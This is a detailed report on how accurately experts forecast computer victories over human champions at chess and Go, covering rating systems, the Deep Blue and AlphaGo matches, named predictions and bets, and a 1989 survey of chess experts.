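# Expert Forecasts of Computer Chess and Go, and What They Show About Predicting Sudden Jumps in AI Ability

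## The games, the ratings and the three things a forecast can get wrong

Chess and Go are two-player board games with no hidden information and no element of chance. Alex Bernstein, an engineer at IBM, wrote the first complete chess program in 1957, according to the company history *IBM's Deep Blue*. Katja Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) dates the first Go program to 1968. Since about the time of those first programs, programmers, players and onlookers have predicted when a computer would beat the best human. That has now happened in both games, so anyone can check the old forecasts. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international Go titles, in 2016.

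Forecasts about chess and Go are easier to check than most forecasts about artificial intelligence. People can argue forever about whether a machine "thinks", but the task in a board game doesn't change. The British Go Association (1999) traces Go back some 3,000 years and describes its rules as essentially unchanged, so a forecaster in 1970 and a spectator in 2016 had the same contest in mind. The decisive matches took place in public and ended in a score. Chess and Go players also had ways to measure strength long before programs played well, so there is a record of how the programs improved as well as of when they won. For chess, Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) charts the top program's rating for every year from 1985 to 2023. Most of the early figures come from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against one another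 and publishes a list of the results.

### How players measure strength

Chess players use the Elo rating, a number for playing strength set so that the difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, dates its adoption by FIDE, the world chess federation, to 1971. If one player's rating is D points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score is

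E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

The expected score, E, is the average number of points per game, counting a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If two players have equal ratings, D = 0 and E is ½. With a lead of 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.32, so E is 1/1.32, or about 0.76. FIDE's official table (2023) gives the same figure for leads of 198 to 206 points. Over a six-game match, a 200-point lead gives an expected result of roughly 4½ points to 1½.

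An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it can be higher than the chance of winning. A player who averages 0.76 might win 76 games in a hundred and lose 24, or win 52 and draw the other 48. FIDE calls its rating scale arbitrary, and the formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so a rating doesn't mean much by itself. After a game, a player's rating moves by a fixed multiple of the gap between the actual and the expected score, so beating an equal earns points and beating a much weaker player earns almost none. A rating therefore sums up how someone has done against a particular pool of opponents. If two pools never play each other, their rating scales can drift apart, which matters a good deal once programs have a pool of their own.

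*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, puts a beginner's rating at around 800. Regan gives 2200 as the informal threshold for a master and 2500 as the requirement for the grandmaster title. The highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, in May 2014. By these figures, the human range, from a beginner to the best human, is a little over 2,000 points wide.

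Go has an older system of ranks. Weaker players hold kyu grades, which count down to 1 kyu as they improve. Next comes 1 dan, and amateur dan grades count up from there, in practice to about 7. Associations disagree about where the scale begins. The British Go Association's *Ratings, Grades and Handicaps* starts novices at about 35 kyu, while *Dan and Kyu ranks*, from the Japanese association Nihon Ki-in, starts them at 25 kyu.

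Go grades are useful because they correspond to handicaps. The weaker player may place stones on the board before the game starts, which amounts to extra opening moves, and each grade of difference is worth about one stone. A 4 dan gives a 1 dan three stones and a 4 kyu seven, and each side should then win about half the games. Between equals, the player who moves second receives about 7 points in compensation, called komi. Tournaments often set komi at 7½, which rules out a draw, so a player's expected score in Go is usually the same as their chance of winning.

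Professionals are ranked separately, from 1 to 9 dan, and their ranks are much closer together than amateur ranks. Encyclopedia.pub puts the gap between professional ranks at perhaps a quarter to a third of a stone, so the whole professional range would span about two to three stones. The British association's figures agree fairly well, equating a 1 dan professional with a 7 dan amateur and a 9 dan professional with a hypothetical 9 dan amateur. A program that had gone from beginner to strong amateur had therefore covered most of the distance to the top, measured in stones, though few spectators would have described its progress that way.

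*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the first AlphaGo paper, equated one amateur dan with roughly 230 Elo points, or a 79% chance of winning. AlphaGo won 494 of 495 even games against other programs, but such a lopsided result gives little indication of the size of its lead, so the researchers also used handicap games to measure it. AlphaGo still won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone, one of the strongest commercial programs, when it gave Crazy Stone four free moves. Go and chess Elo are separate scales, so a rating of 3,000 in one game can't be compared with a rating of 3,000 in the other.

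### The matches

The rest of this report uses five matches as reference points. The chess scores come from IBM's history. The score for the Go match against Fan Hui, then the European champion, comes from Silver and colleagues' 2016 paper, and the scores for the matches against Lee Sedol and Ke Jie come from the British Go Association's *AlphaGo*.

| Date | Game | Program | Human opponent | Program's score | Winner |
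|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1996 | Chess | Deep Blue | Garry Kasparov, world champion | 2–4 | Human |
| May 1997 | Chess | Deep Blue | Garry Kasparov, world champion | 3½–2½ | Program |
| October 2015 | Go | AlphaGo | Fan Hui, European champion | 5–0 | Program |
| March 2016 | Go | AlphaGo | Lee Sedol, 18 international titles | 4–1 | Program |
| May 2017 | Go | AlphaGo | Ke Jie, ranked first in the world | 3–0 | Program |

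The match date is the year a program first beat the reigning or leading human in a serious match, which was 1997 for chess and 2016 for Go. Deep Blue won the opening game of the 1996 match, so a forecast about a single game against the champion came true a year before a forecast about a match. The Go date could also be 2017, when Ke Jie lost, if the human has to be the top-ranked player. These differences of a year are small next to the errors in most long-range forecasts.

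### When did the programs become stronger?

The weaker player can win a six-game match, so the result is weak evidence of which player is stronger. If Deep Blue had lost just one of the games it won in 1997, Kasparov would have won the match 3½–2½. By the Elo formula, Deep Blue's score of 2 out of 6 in 1996 corresponds to a rating about 120 points below Kasparov's, and its 3½ out of 6 in 1997 corresponds to one about 60 points above. IBM improved the machine between the matches, but twelve games are too few to establish a gain of 180 points. Regan notes that the United States Chess Federation treats a rating based on 25 games or fewer as provisional.

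The overtaking date is therefore separate from the match date. It is the year in which the best program's estimated rating passed that of the best human. AI Impacts puts it at 2006 for chess, nine years after the match date. That year the program Rybka 1.2 stood at 2902 on the Swedish list, against 2851 for Kasparov, the highest human rating then on record. AI Impacts is not consistent about this, since its *Historic trends in chess AI* treats the 1997 match as the point where chess programs became superhuman.

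The 2006 figure is uncertain. The Swedish association tests programs on standard hardware, which excludes purpose-built machines like Deep Blue. Its ratings also come from games between programs, which Regan points out do not connect to the human rating system, so a 51-point lead is weak evidence. If the Swedish ratings were 100 points too high or too low relative to human ratings, the crossing would shift by about two years at the list's later rate of increase (from 2902 in 2006 to 3529 in 2019).

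Regan took another approach, estimating ratings from the quality of the moves as judged by a strong engine. By that measure, Deep Blue played at 2915 in the 1996 match, which it lost, and Kasparov at 2610, with margins of error of about 200 points or more on each side. Taken at face value, these ratings would put the overtaking date before the match date, but Regan concedes that the method measures similarity to the judging engine, which may well inflate the ratings of other engines. Judging by later matches, programs seem to have overtaken champions more gradually. Vladimir Kramnik, another world champion, drew 4–4 with the program Deep Fritz in 2002, Kasparov drew two matches with programs in 2003, and Kramnik lost 4–2 to Deep Fritz in 2006. The overtaking date is probably best given as a range, from 1996–97, when one very expensive machine was at about the champion's level, to about 2006,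 when programs for ordinary computers had clearly passed that level.

In Go the two dates nearly coincide. Grace dates the overtaking to 2017. A version of AlphaGo announced in October 2017 won 89 games out of 100 against the version that had played Ke Jie in May. The May version therefore needed to win only about 11% of its games against Ke Jie for the October version to be stronger than him, and it had won all three. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports that a version of AlphaGo had also won all 60 of its online games against top professionals that January, so 2017 looks, if anything, a little late.

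The match date is better for scoring forecasts because it doesn't require an estimate of anyone's strength. A forecast's signed error is the match date minus the forecast date, in years. A forecast that a computer would beat the chess champion in 1987 has a signed error of +10, meaning it was ten years too early, while a forecast of 2003 has an error of −6, meaning it was six years too late. Measured against the overtaking date of 2006, however, the 2003 forecast was three years too early. For chess forecasts that fall between 1997 and 2006, the direction of the error therefore depends on which event the forecaster meant.

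Two kinds of prediction fit this scheme badly. "Never" gives no date to compare with the actual one, and "not within ten years" sets only a lower limit, so it can be marked true or false but not given an error in years. Lead time also matters, because a six-year error is small for a forecast made forty years ahead but very large for one made seven years ahead.

### Measuring a jump

People often describe the machines' victories as sudden. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) provides a measure for testing this. It defines a discontinuity as a jump above the earlier trend, measured in years of progress at the old rate. The size of the discontinuity is the new gain divided by the old yearly rate, minus the years that passed.

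In a hypothetical example, the best program is rated 2,400 and has been gaining 50 Elo points a year. Two years later, a new program reaches 2,900. At the earlier rate, that 500-point gain would have taken ten years. It took two, so the discontinuity is eight years. AI Impacts calls a jump of ten years or more moderate and one of a hundred or more large, so this one would be neither.

The size of the discontinuity depends heavily on which earlier trend the analyst chooses. If the analyst looked further back and settled on 25 points a year, the same 500 points would be worth twenty years of progress, and the discontinuity would be eighteen years. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* acknowledges that researchers judge by eye whether past progress looks linear or exponential and where the current trend began. The method also doesn't count a jump that only returns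 progress to the old trend. If programs had stayed at 2,400 for ten years and then jumped to 2,900, the gain would equal ten years of progress at 50 points a year. Because ten years had passed, the discontinuity would be zero, even though the jump would have shocked anyone following the game.

The ten-year bar is high for a chess program. With progress of 50 points a year, a program would have to gain 550 points in a single year to reach it, enough for an expected score of about 0.96 against the previous year's best program. Much smaller jumps could still surprise forecasters.

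### Three errors that are easy to confuse

A forecast can be wrong about the date, the winner of a particular match, or how abrupt the rise is, and it can be wrong about any one of these while being right about the others. Suppose the best program is 600 points behind the champion and gains a steady 60 points a year, so it will draw level in ten years. A forecaster who thinks it gains only 30 points a year will predict twenty years, which is ten years too late even though progress is steady. Another forecaster, who believes that progress has stalled but that a breakthrough will come in ten years, gets the date exactly right but wrongly predicts a jump.

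Now suppose the program has closed to within 50 points of the champion, and a third person picks the champion to win a six-game match. Under the formula, the champion's expected score is 3.4 points out of 6. That is a small edge, and the program may well win. The prediction would then be wrong even if the forecaster had judged both players' strength perfectly, so a lost match is weak evidence that the forecaster misread the trend.

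So a single forecast date gives no direct information about how abrupt the forecaster expected progress to be. A forecast of "1997" is compatible with forty years of even progress and with a long plateau followed by a leap. Distinguishing between them requires more detailed forecasts, such as separate dates for beating a master, a grandmaster and the champion, or the rating expected in each year. A large signed error doesn't show that a forecaster failed to foresee a jump, since misjudging a steady rate produces the same error. And because expected scores change fastest when two players are nearly level, steady progress can produce a run of wins that looks sudden to spectators.

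### Which forecasts people remember

The supply of forecasts can also mislead, because people repeat predictions that failed badly and have little reason to quote correct ones. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026), a retrospective by DeepMind's co-founder, describes AlphaGo's victory as coming "a decade before many experts thought possible", without naming an expert. Regan's long table of matches between humans and computers supports a less quotable conclusion, that early estimates of the programs' ratings were "basically right".

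Other forecasts were right, and some expert discussions produced no prediction. According to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and won the bet in 1978. *Endgame* also mentions a panel of experts at a 1984 conference who could not agree whether a computer would ever defeat the top human player.

A collection of famous quotations will therefore tend to make experts look worse than they were. It is harder to say whether it will make them look too pessimistic or too optimistic, because writers are tempted to quote the sceptic who predicted another century of waiting once a machine has won, and the enthusiast who promised a win within ten years while the wait goes on. Forecasts collected before the outcome was known, such as a survey with all its answers or a bet with written terms, are safer evidence because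 they include the unremarkable answers as well as the embarrassing ones.

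## Predictions and bets by named experts

Famous predictions are a skewed sample, but the experts who made them often gave a reason, so we can examine why a date was wrong as well as how far off it was. The scoring below treats "within ten years" as a forecast for the tenth year. This may understate the error of experts whose predictions were too early, since they may have had an even earlier year in mind.

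### Chess

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who wrote some of the first artificial intelligence programs, made the most famous forecast, that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years "unless the rules bar it from competition". They cited recent results and the speed of research. Sullivan (1997), in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, quotes the forecast from a 1958 article, while Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original sources of many early AI predictions, cites the same claim from a talk Simon gave in 1957. The signed error is therefore +29 years if the forecast is dated to 1958, or +30 if it is dated to 1957. This quotation is genuine, but Muehlhauser warns that some others from the period may not be. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three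 to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it.

John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI project, bet on a more modest forecast. David Levy, the chess master who bet against him, described the bet in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006). At a party in Edinburgh in the summer of 1968, Levy, then the Scottish champion, beat McCarthy at chess, and McCarthy replied that a program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy had easily beaten a program at an exhibition a few weeks earlier and thought McCarthy had no idea how hard chess was. He offered to bet £500, when he was earning £895 a year. Donald Michie, who ran Edinburgh's machine intelligence department and was hosting the party, asked to take half of McCarthy's side.

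Others joined the bet later. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher, wanted to bet on five years instead of ten, but Levy thought that would be unfair to Papert and accepted a £250 bet from him on the original terms. Ed Kozdrowicki, a chess programmer, bet another £250. Around 1974 Michie raised his bet by £250, bringing the total to £1,250. He planned to help build the winning program.

Levy won the bet in August 1978 by beating the program Chess 4.7 in Toronto, 3½–1½. He then won $1,000 from the computer scientist Dan McCracken, who had bet that a program would beat Levy within the following five years. Deep Thought, a Carnegie Mellon University machine and the forerunner of Deep Blue, beat Levy 4–0 at the end of 1989. McCarthy's forecast that a program would beat Levy was therefore eleven years too early, and the five-year version that Papert preferred was about fifteen years too early.

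A bet is usually better evidence than a remark, because being wrong costs money. But this bet had no written terms, and Kozdrowicki never paid. The four bettors also do not represent AI researchers in general, because Levy looked for people who disagreed with him.

By 1984 the experts on the conference panel mentioned earlier could not agree on whether a computer would ever beat the champion. According to the Deep Thought team's 1990 article in *Scientific American*, Garry Kasparov was asked at a press conference in 1988 whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000. He answered "no way" and offered his advice to any grandmaster who had trouble with computers. Later in 1988, Deep Thought beat Bent Larsen, a grandmaster and former candidate for the world title.

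After Larsen's defeat, it was the programmers who were too optimistic. Hans Berliner, a computer-chess researcher at Carnegie Mellon, predicted that computers would soon be stronger than the champion. Rocks reported the prediction as within three years in a February 1989 newspaper column, *'Deep Thought' in chess*, while Keene (1989) reported it as within four in a March column, *Computer slayer*. Counting from 1989, the signed error is +5 or +4 years. Both versions concern playing strength and don't mention a match, so the overtaking date may be the fairer test. That date is uncertain (1996 to 2006), so Berliner was between three and fourteen years too early.

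The inventor Ray Kurzweil was more accurate in *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), where he expected a computer to become world chess champion by 1998. He extrapolated from a trend, as Levy had in 1986 when he predicted 1997.

| Forecaster and date | Claim | Reason | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1957–58 | A computer will be champion within ten years | Speed of recent research | +29 or +30 |
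| John McCarthy, 1968 | A program will beat David Levy within ten years | Confidence in AI research | Not about the champion; 11 years too early for its own event |
| David Levy, about 1973 | No program will earn the International Master title before 2000; an electronic champion is science fiction | Lack of conceptual progress | No date for the champion |
| ACM conference panel, 1984 | No agreement on whether it will ever happen | None recorded | No date |
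| Garry Kasparov, 1988 | No computer will beat a grandmaster before 2000 | None recorded | Not about the champion; wrong within the year |
| Hans Berliner, 1989 | Computers will be stronger than the champion within three or four years | None quoted, but Deep Thought had just beaten Larsen | +5 or +4 |
| Ray Kurzweil, 1990 | A computer will be champion by 1998 | Growth in computing power | −1 |

### What Levy remembered and what he wrote

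Levy made forecasts about both games over several decades, so he is a good case for comparing an expert's memory of his predictions with the predictions themselves. In February 2016, after AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui and before it played Lee Sedol, he reviewed his own record in *The Games Computers Play*, published by HuffPost UK. He wrote that most of his public predictions about games had turned out to be "spot on", citing the two bets and the article that had named 1997. He counted one Go forecast as correct and admitted that another, which had a program reaching world champion level in about 2035, was wrong.

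His list leaves out his worst chess forecast. Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*, which reprints part of a 1979 interview from the magazine *Omni*, also quotes a remark it dates to six years earlier. Levy was then "tempted to speculate" that no program would become an International Master, the title just below grandmaster, before the turn of the century. He said an electronic world champion belonged only in a science fiction book, and cited a lack of conceptual progress over the previous two decades. Federations don't award titles to programs, but Deep Thought's 4–0 win over Levy, himself an International Master, shows that a program had reached that strength. His International Master forecast was at least eleven years too pessimistic, and he was wrong about the world championship.

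By the time of the *Omni* interview he was "absolutely sure" that a computer would one day be champion. He said he had begun to take the programs seriously at a tournament in Stockholm in 1974. While commentating on a game there, he told the audience he would be very surprised if the program sacrificed a piece for a positional advantage, which it then did. He expected computers to be perhaps a hundred thousand or a million times faster within a decade, and thought the added speed alone would be enough to beat the best players.

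Levy seems to have misremembered his Go forecast. According to the 2016 article, he correctly predicted that no program would win a match against a professional by 1994. In *The intelligent gamer*, Levy (1984) made a much bolder claim for the same year, that no program would play above beginner level. He may have made the other forecast elsewhere. That forecast was very safe, because programs in 1994 were nowhere near good enough to beat a professional, but whether they were still beginners is a close call. The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* reports that in 1998 very strong players could still beat programs after giving them 25 to 30 stones. If such a player was about 6 dan, the programs were roughly 20 to 25 kyu. Levy was about right by the Japanese starting grade of 25 kyu, and probably wrong by the lower British one.

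Memory is also unreliable about a program's playing strength, which forecasters need to know to judge how much it must improve. In 1984 Levy rated the version of Chess 4 that he had beaten at around 1850. In his oral history he estimated his own rating when they played at about 2510 on the same American scale. With a gap of 660 points, the Elo formula predicts that he would score about 4.9 points out of 5. He scored 3½, which corresponds to a gap of about 150 points. He lost one game by trying a reckless opening, but the 1984 figure still looks too low. Later in the same interview he put the program at least 200 points below himself, then went along with the interviewer's suggestion of about 2000.

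None of this looks dishonest. Levy's 2016 account also omits a success. In the 1984 article, he predicted that a program would beat a grandmaster in a tournament game by 1994, and Larsen lost six years before that deadline. But a reader of only the 2016 account would credit Levy with an almost perfect record on chess, and would miss that over about thirteen years he had gone from calling the idea science fiction to giving an exact date.

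The only evidence for the 2035 forecast is his own recollection. He probably did make it, because people seldom invent wrong predictions of their own. In 2016 he wrote that he had been telling anyone who would listen his forecast since 1994, but he didn't say when he first settled on 2035. We therefore don't know how far in advance he predicted that date, or how serious the mistake was.

### Go

Two months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) quoted Piet Hut as saying, "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go," and adding that it could take even longer. Hut was an astrophysicist who liked the game, and he hedged, though writers often quote the line as an expert forecast. He argued that a reasonably intelligent person could learn to beat every existing program within a few months. This was a fair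 description of Go programs in 1997, given the handicaps that strong players could still concede, but it was a weak argument for a century's wait, because the size of a gap doesn't show how fast it is closing.

The Ing Foundation of Taiwan offered more than a million dollars for a Go program that could beat strong young players without a handicap. According to the British Go Association, the offer lapsed after the 2001 tournament, and by then programs had won only the prizes for winning with handicaps of eleven stones or more.

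That year Jonathan Schaeffer, who had built the program that became world checkers champion, said that Go programs of world-championship calibre were "many decades" of research and development away. In *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001), he also wrote that in 1950 it would have seemed unlikely that programs would surpass the best humans at checkers, Othello and Scrabble within fifty years.

By 2014 he was more hopeful, though he no longer gave a time. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), in *Go-bot, go*, expected programs "eventually" to match Go's grand masters. The new development was Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a position by playing out many random games from it and counting the wins. They wrote that programs had improved dramatically after researchers first applied Monte Carlo methods to Go around 2005, but that progress had slowed in the previous few years.

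Other forecasters did give a timeframe in 2014. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, told *Wired* that it might take ten years, though he didn't like making predictions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that Go programs were improving by about one dan a year and might beat the champion in about a decade.

Less than a year later, Demis Hassabis reportedly said in a talk in Cambridge that Go would be "a solved problem, in Artificial Intelligence terms, by about 2016". The report comes from *Go and AI* (Matthews, 2015), an online forum post written the day after the talk by Charles Matthews, a 3 dan player who had taught Hassabis Go at university. Matthews added that DeepMind apparently had a program at about his own level.

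The word "solved" misled some of his readers. Game researchers use it to mean perfect play, and an article carried by MacSurfer that January had called a solution to chess or Go unlikely "in our lifetimes". Matthews then explained that the wording was his, and that he was sure Hassabis had meant the level Deep Blue had reached in chess. If so, the forecast was exactly right, although the published version was Matthews's paraphrase.

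| Forecaster and date | Claim | Reason | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piet Hut, 1997 | Perhaps a hundred years, maybe longer | A novice could soon beat every program | −81 |
| Jonathan Schaeffer, 2001 | Many decades | None quoted | −15 or worse, if "many" means at least three |
| David Levy, some time after 1994 | About 2035 | Too many moves; experts can't explain their judgement | −19 |
| Feng-hsiung Hsu, 2007 | Within ten years | Faster hardware will make brute force work | −1 |
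| Rémi Coulom, 2014 | Maybe ten years | None quoted | −8 |
| Nick Bostrom, 2014 | About a decade | Programs were gaining about a dan a year | −8 |
| Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014 | Eventually | Random playouts combined with some knowledge | No date |
| Demis Hassabis, 2015 | About 2016 | DeepMind's program was already strong | 0 |

Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Just Mastered Go, But One Game Still Gives AI Trouble* reports that when DeepMind announced its success in January 2016, Hassabis said it had come five to ten years earlier than even experts expected. The forecasts that Coulom and Bostrom made in 2014 support his claim, and Hsu's forecast is the clearest exception. Conn (2016), in *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?*, quotes Francesca Rossi, an AI scientist at IBM, who said that researchers "did not expect this to happen so soon".

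### Hsu's right date and wrong method

Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's designers, argued in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007) that a world-champion-level Go machine was possible within ten years, using the same brute force, or exhaustive search, that had worked in chess. Go programmers of the time mostly dismissed the idea. Hsu thought they were repeating the mistake of chess programmers, who had spent three decades trying to make programs consider only the moves a human would find sensible.

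He had to get around two obstacles. The more obvious was the number of possible moves, which he put at about 200 per turn in Go, against about 38 in chess. If a program looks d moves ahead and has b choices at each, a full search covers b^d positions. At Deep Blue's usual depth of 12 moves (counting each player's moves separately), that is about 10^19 positions in chess. Programs avoid most of this work through alpha-beta pruning, which drops a move as soon as another has proved better and cuts the total to about b^(d/2), or a few billion.

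In null-move pruning, a newer technique, the program supposes that the player skips a turn. If the position still looks good after a shallow search, the program stops searching that line. Hsu estimated that the two techniques together reduce the total to about b^(d/4) positions. With 200 choices per move (b) and a depth of 12 moves (d), that is 200³, or 8 million positions, far fewer than Deep Blue needed in chess without null-move pruning.

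Judging those positions was harder. A chess program can judge a position fairly well by adding up the pieces, but a Go program has to work out which groups of stones the opponent could still capture. Hsu estimated that settling one group's fate may take a search of 1,000 to 1,000,000 positions, and ten or more groups may be in doubt at once, each affecting the others. He hoped that a program could store the result of each local fight and reuse it until something nearby changed. If so, a full evaluation might take no more computation than settling a single group.

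He expected better hardware to make up for that, with a factor of 100 from newer chips, another 100 from running 480 of them in parallel and a further 100 from ten more years of progress in chip-making. Together, these would make a machine a million times as fast as Deep Blue. That would be just about enough even at the top of his range, where an evaluation would take as much computation as a million positions.

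AlphaGo won before Hsu's deadline, but with a different method from the one he expected. It combined Monte Carlo search with neural networks, trained on human games, that proposed moves and evaluated positions. According to the first AlphaGo paper, the program evaluated thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. Hsu had expected a champion Go program to need a million times more searching than Deep Blue, so his estimate was too high by a factor of about a billion.

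Hsu's forecast got the date right, but it is weak evidence that he could have dated the next such event. He was right that Go programs didn't have to wait for experts to explain their thinking, and that growing computing power would matter. But his ten-year forecast depended on pruning, storing local results and special chips, and AlphaGo's success is no evidence that those would have worked. His interest in the outcome also calls for some caution, since he was organising a student project at Microsoft Research Asia to test the plan.

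### Believing that the game needs human understanding

Many forecasters thought a champion program would have to understand the game as people do, and this is a common explanation for why their dates were wrong. Muehlhauser quotes a history of the field according to which early researchers believed that anyone who grasped the essence of great chess would have reached "the core of human intellectual behavior". David Fotland, who wrote a leading Go program, told The New York Times in 1997 that brute-force search was worthless for Go and that a program had to "play smart like a person".

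The same belief produced errors in opposite directions, which is a problem for this explanation. McCarthy held it and was too optimistic. When he paid up in 1978, he wrote to Levy that he had expected an intelligent program to win and was sorry all the real progress had come from brute force. Levy was too pessimistic about Go, although he held a version of the same belief. He explained in 2016 that strong Go players often can't say why a move is best or a position better, and he had not seen how programmers could make rapid progress without that information. To get a date from the belief, a forecaster also has to guess how soon machines will understand things as people do. Many researchers in the 1950s and 1960s thought this was close, but few did by the 1990s.

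Forecasters' beliefs about whether computing power would be enough correlate more with the size of their errors than with the direction. Hsu and Kurzweil, who relied on growing computing power, were each within a year. Levy's chess forecasts improved once he accepted, with some regret, that speed would be enough. Berliner made his forecast when brute force already dominated computer chess and was off by four or five years, still a much smaller error than Simon and Newell's. This evidence is only suggestive, because there are so few cases and most of the better forecasts came later, when there was less time left to misjudge.

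The belief was also partly true of Go. Fotland was right that a strong program would need to recognise patterns, but he and Levy were wrong to assume that someone would have to write the patterns down. AlphaGo learned from records of experts' moves, and picked up much of what the experts couldn't put into words. ChessBase's *Forget chess* had instead predicted that brute force would master Go before any breakthrough in simulating human intuition, but AlphaGo fits that forecast no better than Fotland's.

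### What the insiders knew

Levy himself explained his 2035 error more simply, saying he had failed to allow for Hassabis deciding to work on Go. This explains a good deal about the forecasts made in 2014 and 2015. Hassabis knew that DeepMind had a program of about 3 dan strength, that new methods were still improving it, and what resources the company could give it. Members of the Go forum knew little of this. One offered to bet "a few grand" against 2016, and another wrote that whoever made such statements didn't know what he was talking about.

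The methods were already public. Within an hour of Matthews's post, another member had linked to a paper, written partly by DeepMind researchers, on a neural network that predicted professional moves. Two hours later someone outlined how to combine such a network with Monte Carlo search, a design close to what DeepMind built. He mentioned that some people expected it to produce a professional-level program, but he thought that was a leap of faith.

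Outsiders could see less of the scale and speed. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* notes that one event in November 2014 used dual-core laptops. Eleven months later, AlphaGo played Fan Hui on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips. Anyone judging progress by ordinary tournaments saw programs running on a tiny fraction of the hardware a large company could supply.

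Some public signs of progress in computer Go had appeared by the end of 2015. The Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* describes a Facebook program that gained two or three dan in a few months and reached a solid 5 dan. It also describes an experimental version of the program Zen that briefly ranked around 7 dan in January 2016. A forecaster who had followed these programs would have had good reason to revise a 2014 estimate.

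Inside knowledge helped much less in earlier decades. Simon and Newell worked at the centre of AI research, and their forecast was off by about thirty years. Michie planned to help build the program that would beat Levy, raised his stake because of this, and lost. Berliner worked at the university where students were building Deep Thought, but the date he predicted was still too early. People inside a project know its plans and have every reason to believe in them, but that doesn't help them foresee obstacles they haven't reached yet. Hassabis made his forecast about thirteen months before the match, when a strong program was already running, and inside knowledge is very useful at that stage. Ten years before the event, it seems to have helped very little and may even have made forecasters too hopeful.

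Forecasters can allow for the chance that a secret project exists, even if they can't know what it is doing. In chess, according to the Computer History Museum, the world champion seemed within reach after programs beat two respected grandmasters, and IBM was interested in the recognition a win would bring. If a goal attracts money once it looks close, the final progress may be faster than the earlier record suggests. A forecaster in 2014 could have shortened their estimate for Go for that reason, without knowing anything about DeepMind's plans.

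### Which way the errors lean

In chess, programmers tended to be too optimistic and chess players too pessimistic. Rocks wrote in 1989 that the programmers' predictions had been "wildly optimistic" and that every chess writer who said "never" had been proved wrong. The named cases mostly fit this pattern. Simon, Newell, McCarthy and Berliner gave dates that were too early, while Kasparov and the young Levy, both strong players, were too pessimistic. Averaging the signed errors would hide this split and make the experts as a group look more optimistic than they were, because the optimists gave dates and most sceptics didn't.

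Nobody in the table gave too early a date for Go. Apart from Hassabis, everyone who gave a date named one later than 2016, including both people who wrote Go programs and people who only played the game. This is partly because a forecast made two years before an event can be at most two years too early, but any number of years too late. Coulom and Bostrom, speaking in 2014, could therefore have scored +2 at most. Simon and Newell made their chess forecast almost forty years before the event, and the date they gave was too early by most of that time.

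Comparing the wait each forecaster expected with the actual wait avoids this problem. Simon and Newell expected about a quarter of the actual wait, and Berliner expected half or a little less. Hsu was almost exactly right. Hut and Coulom both expected about five times the actual wait, although Coulom knew far more about Go programs and his signed error was a tenth the size of Hut's. On this measure too, the Go forecasters predicted too late a date and the AI researchers who forecast chess predicted too early a date.

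The difference between the chess and Go forecasts may be due as much to when they were made as to the game. Muehlhauser reads several histories as showing that AI researchers became more cautious in the 1970s, after their early promises failed, and all the Go forecasts here date from after that. There is no Go forecast from 1958 to compare with Simon and Newell's chess forecast. Selective quotation probably adds to the contrast, since a Go programmer's failed promise of a champion by 1990 would be hard to find now.

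## Surveys of experts

Surveys largely avoid the problem of selective quotation, but few surveys about games are old enough to check. In 1989 David Levy asked people at a computer chess tournament when the champion would lose to a computer. In 1990 three researchers in the Netherlands agreed on forecasts for a list of games, and one of them, Jaap van den Herik, repeated the exercise with others around 2000. In 2016 Katja Grace asked machine learning researchers about several games that computers hadn't yet mastered.

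### Chess in 1989

Levy was a commentator at the World Computer Chess Championship in Edmonton, Canada, where he asked in what year a chess program would be able to defeat the human world champion. Deep Thought won all five of its games at the event, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. Levy and Monty Newborn printed the answers of 43 computer scientists and strong players in their 1991 book *How Computers Play Chess*. *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993) gives the main results in a discussion on an internet chess newsgroup.

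| Respondent | Answer | Signed error |
|---|---|---|
| Feng-hsiung Hsu | 1994 | +3 |
| Larry Kaufman | 1995 | +2 |
| Robert Hyatt | 2000 | −3 |
| Median of the group | About 2000 | About −3 |
| Mean of those who named a year | 2005 | −8 |
| David Levy | 2014 | −17 |
| David Cahlander | Never | No date |

The median is an estimate by Jay Whitley, who summarised the book for the newsgroup. It is a better summary than the mean because a median can include answers of "never" by counting them as later than every date, while a mean has to leave them out. If half the answers were 2000 or earlier, the more pessimistic half must have averaged 2010 or later for the mean to be 2005.

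The median respondent expected to wait eleven years, and the champion lost after eight. That is a good forecast compared with the individual predictions, but the respondents disagreed widely. The named answers alone span twenty years and also include "never". Levy's answer is odd, since his 1986 extrapolation had given a much earlier year (1994 in Whitley's summary of the book, 1997 in Levy's later account). When he reviewed his record in 2016, he counted the extrapolation and left out the survey.

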